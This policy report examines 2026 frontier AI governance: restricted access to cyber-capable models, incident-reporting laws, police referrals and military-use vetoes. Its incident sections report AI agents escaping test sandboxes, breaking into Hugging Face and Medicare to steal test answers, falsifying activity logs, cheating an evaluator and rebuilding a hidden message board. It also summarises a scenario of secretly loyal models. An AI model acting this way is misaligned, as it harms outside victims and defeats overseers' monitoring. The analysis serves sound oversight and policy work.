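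Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in a cyberattack, and it argued that such abilities should spread gradually because defenders need them too. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the released version was not the most dangerous model available. All these figures come from Moonshot's own test. The UK AI Security Institute later found the released model comparable to Mythos 5 on the institute's newer simulated networks, which suggests that the reduction did little to preserve the head start of Anthropic's chosen users.

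A company that restricts the strongest version of its model may still give away some of that version's ability through the public one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best answers. Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, which left little time for such training. Testing found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking.

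### Defenders who are left out

Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital serving one city could never meet that standard. Starting with suppliers still makes sense, because a repair by Microsoft reaches thousands of hospitals, most of which write little software and have few people who could use Mythos well. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group, and it added organizations from all three.

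Indirect protection has gaps. Suppose a hospital uses infusion pumps from a small manufacturer that does not have Mythos and so cannot use it to check them for flaws. The hospital also runs a common operating system whose maker does have Mythos. That maker finds a flaw and publishes a fix on May 1, but the hospital needs six weeks to test and install it. The hospital is in greater danger during those weeks because attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw, as researchers later did with Firefox using an open-weight model. Early access makes the hospital safer only once the fix is installed.

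The hospital's pumps are worse off because nobody with access to Mythos has examined their software by the end of August, when an open-weight model of similar ability appears. If the manufacturer gets access in October and issues a fix in December, attackers will have had three months to find the same flaws. A manufacturer that Anthropic had invited could have fixed them before the open-weight model appeared. The hospital had no say in which of its suppliers Anthropic invited and probably does not know which ones were.

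Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Project Glasswing had roughly 200 members, about one in a thousand of those who would need the tools if the total is 200,000.

Small organizations can now apply for Defense Access, even on an inexpensive subscription. They must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and stricter rules apply from December 15. These conditions are reasonable, because a thief who took over an account would also get access to the model. But a water utility with no security staff cannot meet them. Subsidies may help. OpenAI has a six-month program for utilities and community banks, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million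 in credits for open-source security. But neither provides the permanent staff who would install the repairs.

It is easy to exaggerate how much organizations lose when they don't get access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful break-ins still rely on basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which organizations can fix without a frontier model. They also wrote that AI did not yet give attackers a way into well-maintained systems, but that claim looks weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into the UK's hardened test network.

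### What the UK and the EU obtained

Britain got early access to Mythos through its AI Security Institute, which tested the model in April. British intelligence officials said they had access through the institute too. In return, the institute could offer to test the model's abilities, and its staff later helped examine Fable's safeguards.

In April the European Commission said that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. By May 11 OpenAI was discussing access to its own new model with the Commission, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials were due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on May 28 to ask for access to Mythos (Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI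 Model* (2026)). A few days later, the June expansion of Project Glasswing included ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Being on the list did not give ENISA immediate access to Mythos. ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The American export order then interrupted the talks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA eventually received Mythos 5 for defensive use only, without the newer version, 5.1. Britain's institute had not received 5.1 at that point either, according to an unnamed insider, so early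 access to one model did not guarantee access to the next.

By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on some of the institute's tests. After months of negotiation, ENISA had therefore gained a lead of perhaps two months over the general public, including criminals.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied governments negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee from Anthropic alone would offer little protection against a US government order, because the company must obey American law whatever it has promised abroad. The US government would have to be a party too, and it would probably want an exception for emergencies, which is when an ally would most need the model. The Commission and ENISA are planning a common European approach to access and a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The EU would still need permission to use a model, but these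 measures would let it start quickly once permission was granted.

### The arguments over company discretion

The best argument for letting companies choose who gets access is that they can act quickly. Some of Anthropic's partners were using Mythos several weeks before the public launch, while many federal technology leaders were still waiting for guidance two months after the launch. Requiring a public authority to approve every recipient might have used up much of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed models have had over open-weight ones.

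The developer also knows the model best at the start. Anthropic had seen which kinds of software Mythos could break, so it could judge which suppliers needed access most urgently. That advantage shrinks as outsiders test the model, and a company cannot decide from technical knowledge alone whether a hospital in Poland should get access before a bank in New York.

Secrecy also has a purpose, because a complete public list of recipients would show attackers which organizations were not getting help. For flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it beforehand. This argument justifies hiding the names of recipients and their flaws, but not the criteria for choosing recipients. Companies can publish criteria without a list of members, as Anthropic did in October.

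Companies also have a financial interest in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos, and that selective access lets both companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous for general sale. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic, were among the first partners, but they also run much of the world's computing infrastructure, so any sensible list would have included them anyway. The choice of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks is harder to assess because they compete with security firms that Anthropic did not name.

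The conflict of interest has grown since then. A security firm that wants to use the less restricted models in its work for customers needs Anthropic's separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, so it can decide how some of its competitors use its best technology. There is no public evidence that it has abused this position, but a rejected firm that suspected abuse would have nobody independent to ask. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work, but in October it kept control of its own program.

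### Whether early access reduced harm

By late May, Anthropic and its first partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, which is good evidence that the chosen organizations made use of their early access. Developers fixed the flaws in OpenBSD and the video software before Anthropic described them publicly, so in those cases early access almost certainly removed a danger that would have grown once other models could find the same flaws.

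The total is much weaker evidence about harm, because it counts flaws found rather than attacks prevented, and it comes from the company that ran the program. Some of the flaws might never have attracted an attacker. Others may have stayed open for months, since Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software protects the hospital only after the supplier has written a fix and the hospital has installed it.

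A better measure would be the share of these flaws that users had repaired by late August, when an open-weight model with similar abilities was due. Researchers could also compare break-ins at Glasswing members with those at similar organizations that Anthropic left out. The comparison would need care, because Anthropic chose members partly for their importance, which also makes them attractive targets. Researchers would also need the members' names, most of which are secret.

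## What companies must tell regulators and the public about dangers

Outsiders can judge how a company handles a dangerous model only if they know about the danger. Laws in California and the European Union now require frontier AI companies to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, and a New York law will take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws clearly required companies to report the break-ins by AI agents that became public in 2026.

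### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and lets the government check it.

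SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

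- someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

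New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill lacked "adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March she signed amendments that brought the two closer. The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a law with the same definition of an incident.

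The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk." It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The act doesn't specify how many days companies have to report a serious incident, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google does: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

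| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | Essentially the same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts as an incident | The four kinds above | The same four kinds | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
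| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Military and security exemptions | Lawful activity of the federal government; companies may redact published documents for national security | Lawful activity of the federal government | Systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes |
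| Research exemptions | None in general, but deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count | As in California | Models made only for scientific research, and most testing before release |

Braidwood (2026), who runs a company that sells compliance tools, reports the New York penalties. EU penalties can be far larger. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but only up to $1 million per violation in California, or 0.002 percent of its turnover. A fine that small is unlikely to change a decision about a major product. In the United States, bad publicity and the threat of a lawsuit probably matter more.

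### The White House Accord

There is no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the accord as a "self-regulatory safety framework." Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

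The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may have little to measure the companies against. The commitments are also voluntary promises to the president, so missing a deadline does not itself violate a statute, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a false public promise as deception. The Accord still goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

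### Why the attack on Hugging Face did not count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

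Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged the board, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. A group of state attorneys general complained in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI traced the attack to its own products only after Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI.

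Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that each part of its definition was uncertain. The agents might have been deceiving OpenAI or just using every available means to finish the task. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke a real attack on an outside company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. They thought the hardest part to show would be a materially greater catastrophic risk. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

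Evidence published later strengthens the case that models used deceptive techniques. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a UN scientific panel concluded that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. After OpenAI erased the message board, agents built another within days. It would now be hard to argue that no model had used deceptive techniques, but lawyers could still disagree about the catastrophic risk.

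This definition is flawed because a company may need a long investigation to decide whether its model was deceptive, and it must give the state the information that might justify an investigation only if it decides that the model was. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every security breach at an AI company. That concern is reasonable if each report takes weeks of work, but a wider duty would add little work for companies, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use.

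Such a short report would also have given the state less information than OpenAI gave the public. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate, but only for the period from June 26 to July 13. The researchers agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been adequate. U.S. Representative Greg Casar separately asked for logs of the incidents and complained that OpenAI had not released them (Office of Rep. Casar (2026)).

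OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Kuang, 2026). In November, his administration recommended broader incident reporting.

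The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53's definition of an incident to act. He opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued, arguing that poor safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The duty to publish may also be easier to enforce than the duty to report incidents, because it does not depend on harm and anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Few outsiders can check whether a company's agents deceived it. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including of loss of control.

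### The Medicare breach and the three deadlines

The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on June 19 had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to documents reported by Information Age. It then got Medicare's server to carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found the incident during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs," and its security team had recorded it by August 12.

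Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, received OpenAI's email on September 10, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to identify the incident, then waited at least another 29 before telling the agency. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

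| Rule | Deadline, counting from August 12 | How late OpenAI's email was | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | August 27 | 14 days | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | August 15 | 26 days | No, because it was not yet in force, and it uses the same definition |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 days | Probably not, because the victim was outside the EU and the agent was in internal use |

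If the three deadlines had applied to OpenAI, it would have missed them all. But every deadline in the table starts when the company discovers the incident, so even New York's 72 hours could have brought the news forward only to mid-August. A company that searches its records slowly therefore gets more time than one that monitors its agents closely. Shortening the deadline would help less than requiring companies to watch for such incidents.

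A report under SB 53 would not necessarily have reached Australia either. It goes to California's emergency office, which may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. The law does not list the victim or foreign governments as recipients, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without the companies' names. The 24-hour rule requires notice to an appropriate authority only when an incident threatens death or serious injury.

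When the Australian government announced the Medicare breach, it was still checking whether agents had compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Other companies' incidents and the European response

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported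 in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three such systems.

Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic or Meta cases. Anthropic found its cases after another company's disclosure prompted it to look, which suggests that one public report can be more useful than several confidential ones. Some incidents come out against a company's wishes. According to Nolan (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Some of Reuters' information came from unnamed employees who had known for weeks. SB 53 protects employees who take serious safety concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but it does not list journalists.

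By mid-October, the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

The companies' best defense is probably the research exemption, which covers testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that these tests count as such because they ended up in the real world, although nobody intended that. The exemption is also a weaker defense for any model that customers could already use when the company tested it. If the exemption does apply, Europe's rules fail at the stage when companies run their most capable models with the fewest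 safeguards.

### When a company should warn the police about a user

The same question arises when the danger comes from a customer. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 because they described gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert Canadian police. Managers decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

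OpenAI's policy at the time was to contact the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that the conversations did not show one. It contacted the police after the shooting. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account, which it linked to the banned one only after the police released the attacker's name.

At the end of February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules. Staff may now refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. The company also promised to consult mental health and behavioral experts, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, and get better at detecting banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. These are company policies, so OpenAI can change them again.

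The law left OpenAI to decide whether to tell the police. Canadian and American privacy laws allow a company to give the police information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but generally do not require it to. SB 53 would not have required a report even after the shooting, since eight deaths are far below its threshold of more than 50. EU law is stricter for hosting services, which must promptly tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Since the 1970s, California's courts have required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Such a duty would be harder for an AI company to meet than for a therapist who knows the patient, because the company has to pick out a few dangerous people from an enormous number of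 strangers.

This makes false alarms hard to avoid. In a hypothetical population of 100 million users, suppose that 10 are planning an attack, and that software flags 9 of them along with 0.01 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, including novelists, worried parents and people in distress, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. If human reviewers then cleared 99 percent of the harmless users and missed one attacker, the company would send the police about 108 names, 8 of them correct:

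8 / (8 + 100) ≈ 7.4 percent

Sending all 10,000 names would be indefensible because it would overwhelm the police and expose thousands of innocent people to visits from armed officers. Sending 108 is much easier to defend. Reporting may also lead people who fear the police to stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and some of them might otherwise have accepted its suggestion to get help.

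Software had already passed the Tumbler Ridge case to human reviewers, and some of them thought it serious enough to report to the police. The argument about false alarms is much weaker once people have reviewed a case, so OpenAI's old rule was probably too strict. A report might still not have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the attacker, had visited the home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. About eight months before the attack, a report would have given them new information, but nobody can know what they would have done with it.

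### Military use and regulators that are also customers

All three laws treat military use differently from civilian use. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law uses California's definition and so has the same exclusion, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU exempts AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A model that a company also sells to civilians must still meet the rules for general-purpose models, but the military system built on it does not have to.

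Suppose a model directs a weapon without meaningful human supervision, misidentifies a wedding as a military convoy and kills 60 people. If a private company operated the weapon, the death toll would be high enough to require a report in California. If the US military operated it, a report would be required only if the strike was unlawful, and the government's own lawyers would normally decide that first. The model's developer might not know about the deaths. Anthropic, for example, cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov. The military may investigate such a strike, but these laws give relatives and the public no right to learn how the model contributed.

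Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public report about a failed targeting system could show an enemy how to defeat it. That risk justifies sending the report confidentially to someone outside the chain of command, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general, but it does not justify having no report. SB 53 already applies this distinction to companies, which may redact published documents for national security but must keep the full versions for five years.

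Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate AI companies while depending on them for their own operations. The Trump administration was in that position with Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. A government in that position may be reluctant to publicize a flaw in a system it relies on, or may punish a supplier for reasons unrelated to safety.

State regulators are more independent of the military than federal ones, but their role could shrink. California's emergency office can let companies follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. New York's new office will have a similar power, according to Davis Polk. If the federal government adopted such a standard and the states accepted it, companies could report incidents only to the federal government, which is also one of their most important customers.

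## Who should have the last word: the main arguments

Contracts, court rulings and reporting laws have settled who holds some of the power over military AI, but not who should hold it. Democratic accountability is an argument for giving the government the last word. Freedom to refuse, technical knowledge and protection against abuse are arguments for the companies, but none of them gives a company a general right to overrule an elected government.

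### Democratic accountability

The case for the government has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Elected officials, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how a democracy uses force.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. Suppliers should therefore not impose such restrictions.

Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, made a similar case. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business." He objects to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

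That concession creates a difficulty. A company that declines to sell decides only what it will do itself. Officials can still buy from a competitor, build their own system or ask Congress to compel supply. A partial refusal, such as offering Claude for everything except two uses, gives officials more than a complete refusal does, so if a complete refusal leaves the decision with them, a partial one should too.

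Defenders of the argument can reply that declining to supply a use becomes a decision about force when the military needs that use sooner than it can replace the product. Suppose an army has built its air defense planning around one AI model and would need six months to replace it. If the supplier adds a restriction during a war, the supplier decides for those six months whether the army can do what the restriction forbids. If the restriction was in the original contract, officials chose to rely on a limited product and could have kept a second one ready. The company is therefore most to blame when it adds a restriction after the military has come to depend on its product.

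*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* lists six things a state should control but can lose to an AI supplier: which AI outputs may inform which operations, how tasks are divided among models, when versions change, what the system refuses, what records it keeps, and who approves the final action. An officer may approve every strike and still lack real control if a supplier has fixed the available options. The paper proposes making models replaceable and asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. It does not test such a system, but its proposal rightly makes the buyer responsible for avoiding dependence.

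Anthropic's two bans were not a surprise of this kind, because both had applied since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Competitors were also ready to sell on looser terms. The accountability argument therefore gave the Pentagon a good reason to buy elsewhere, but much less reason to punish Anthropic, since Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline government business.

The argument also assumes that officials are accountable in practice. Many military uses of AI are secret, and voters cannot judge decisions they never hear about. This secrecy weakens the government's claim to the last word, but officials still answer to Congress and the courts in ways that a chief executive does not, so the company's claim is no better.

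### Freedom to refuse

The argument from conscience starts with individuals:

1. People may decline work they believe is seriously wrong, unless they have taken on a duty to do it.
2. They keep this freedom when they work together in a company.
3. Building and maintaining a model for a particular use is a way of taking part in that use.
4. A company and its staff may therefore decline to supply a model for uses they think wrong.

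American law recognizes parts of this. In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014), the Supreme Court let closely held companies claim a religious exemption from a federal rule on health insurance. But in Gillette v. United States (1971), it held that a man who objected only to a particular war could not avoid the draft as a conscientious objector. Anthropic resembles that objector because it supports most military work but refuses two kinds. The comparison helps the government only if the company has a duty to serve, and no one had imposed that duty on Anthropic.

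The second premise is the easiest to attack. An employer can usually find another engineer to do a task that one refuses. But when a frontier company refuses a customer, a few executives decide for thousands of employees, some of whom may disagree, and the customer may find nothing as good elsewhere. The law has long required railways and telephone companies to serve customers they might prefer to turn away, partly because those customers had nowhere else to go.

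A defender of the company's freedom can answer that a railway carries every passenger on the same train, whereas a demand to retrain a model would make engineers build something they object to. This answer is strong against forced retraining but weaker against an order to supply an existing model without a contractual ban, which would require no new work from the engineers. The company therefore has the most freedom before it has sold anything, and less as customers come to rely on it and alternatives disappear.

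Freedom to refuse may also change very little, because competitors can take the work. Sahoo and colleagues argue that responsibility also fades as more people share it. In their illustrative model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce among n actors is

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

where α is the chance that each actor coordinates with the others. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, only about 13 percent remains. They propose a protected veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research, and their model sets enforceable responsibility to 100 percent once such a veto exists. That is an assumption, not a finding, so the model cannot show that a veto would work.

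Sahoo and colleagues' moral argument is more useful. They would give binding votes to those at risk, such as communities under surveillance and people living where armies use autonomous weapons. Refusal would then protect those people's interests as well as the supplier's conscience. They concede that hostile groups might gain control of the veto.

A company that claims this freedom against the government should also grant it to its own staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it. If an AI company's engineers risk their careers by objecting, the company has a much weaker claim to speak for their consciences.

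### Technical knowledge

The argument from knowledge is about error:

1. An AI model that fails at a military task can kill people whom nobody meant to harm.
2. The developer knows better than the customer where its model fails.
3. Whoever knows most about the failures should set the limits on use.
4. The developer should therefore set them.

This can justify only limits based on reliability. One way to identify them is to ask whether the company would lift the restriction if the model never made a mistake. Anthropic's stated reason for banning lethal autonomous warfare was mostly that Claude was not reliable enough, so a perfect model would remove most of the objection. But a perfect model would also make mass surveillance more effective, which would strengthen Anthropic's main objection to it. Anthropic's claim that Claude might collect more than a user intended is about reliability, but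 is a small part of its case for banning mass surveillance.

Even on reliability, a developer can know how often a model fails without knowing whether the risk is worth taking. Suppose a model used in air defense mistakes 2 percent of civilian aircraft for hostile ones, while tired human crews mistake 4 percent. Using the model would halve the danger, even though a 2 percent error rate sounds unacceptable on its own. The developer knows the model's error rate, but the comparison also requires the crews' rate, which the military knows. The third premise is therefore too strong. The developer's knowledge supports a duty to tell the customer about failures, which is less than a right to forbid the use.

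The developer's advantage also shrinks after delivery, because the Pentagon sees how Claude Gov performs in service and Anthropic does not.

The developer can reply that a customer may ignore a warning, especially a customer that puts speed first, as Hegseth's January memorandum did. The passengers on a misidentified aircraft would have no say in that decision. But a developer cannot be relied on to protect them either, because it may play down its system's failures in order to win a sale, or present a moral objection as a technical one. The reply supports having a second party check the evidence, but that party need not be the company.

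### Protection against abuse

The argument from abuse concerns a government that may not deserve obedience:

1. Rulers have needed many people's cooperation to abuse their power, and refusals by those people have limited the abuse.
2. AI could do the same work without refusing.
3. A supplier that limits what its AI will do can replace part of this lost protection.
4. Suppliers should therefore be free to keep some limits, even against an elected government.

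*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, develops the first two premises. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Someone staging a coup today must win over soldiers, but would not need to if they had autonomous weapons that obeyed only them. The army would not have to be fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

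Forethought is concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and some of its scenarios also require armies to deploy autonomous weapons widely. A milder version of the danger requires neither. Profiling a city's residents from their location records would once have required many analysts, any of whom might have refused or told a journalist. If an AI system does the job, few people are left who could do either.

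The obvious objection is that powerful companies are dangerous for the same reason, so giving them the last word would not protect anyone from a coup by their own leaders. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make later models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation of models passes this loyalty on to the next, and the military eventually buys models that have it.

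The power to refuse work is less dangerous than the power to give orders, because a company cannot spy on or arrest anyone just by refusing. But if the state cannot replace a company, that company can threaten to refuse work to get other things it wants. Forethought therefore recommends limits on both sides: contract terms that restrict what governments do with AI, closer government oversight of AI companies, and several independent suppliers for military systems.

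The last recommendation weakens the third premise. An order that passes through many officials needs all of them to cooperate, whereas a government that can choose among suppliers needs only one. Suppose an abusive order requires 20 officials, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the government can instead use any one of three AI suppliers, each with the same chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is

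0.1³ = 0.001

Real decisions are not independent, and a superior can replace a single official who refuses. Suppliers might also refuse far more often than officials do. Even so, refusals by competing suppliers are a poor substitute for refusals by people whose cooperation the order requires.

Forethought expected contract terms to be hard to remove because a government cannot rewrite them on its own. In 2026, however, the Pentagon avoided Anthropic's terms by excluding the company and using competitors that had accepted looser ones.

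### Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how an army at war can depend on a private supplier it cannot replace, although Starlink is not an AI system. Ukraine has no real alternative to Starlink or its military version, Starshield, according to *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* (Cook, 2026). Musk said in October 2026 that the Ukrainian front line "would collapse immediately" without Starlink.

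In 2022, Musk declined an emergency request to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea, where it had never been on. He said he feared that extending it would make his company complicit in a "major" act of war and escalate the conflict, according to DW. In the best-known account, Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage to stop a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, as TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reports.

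An actual Starlink shutdown does appear to have happened near Kherson in late September 2022. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk told an engineer to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive (*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, Daily Asian Age, 2025). Surveillance drones lost their connection, as did long-range artillery units that used it for aiming, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). An attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. Mishchenko's *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (2025) reports that Musk feared a nuclear response, as did some American officials. Musk has denied ever disabling Ukraine's terminals.

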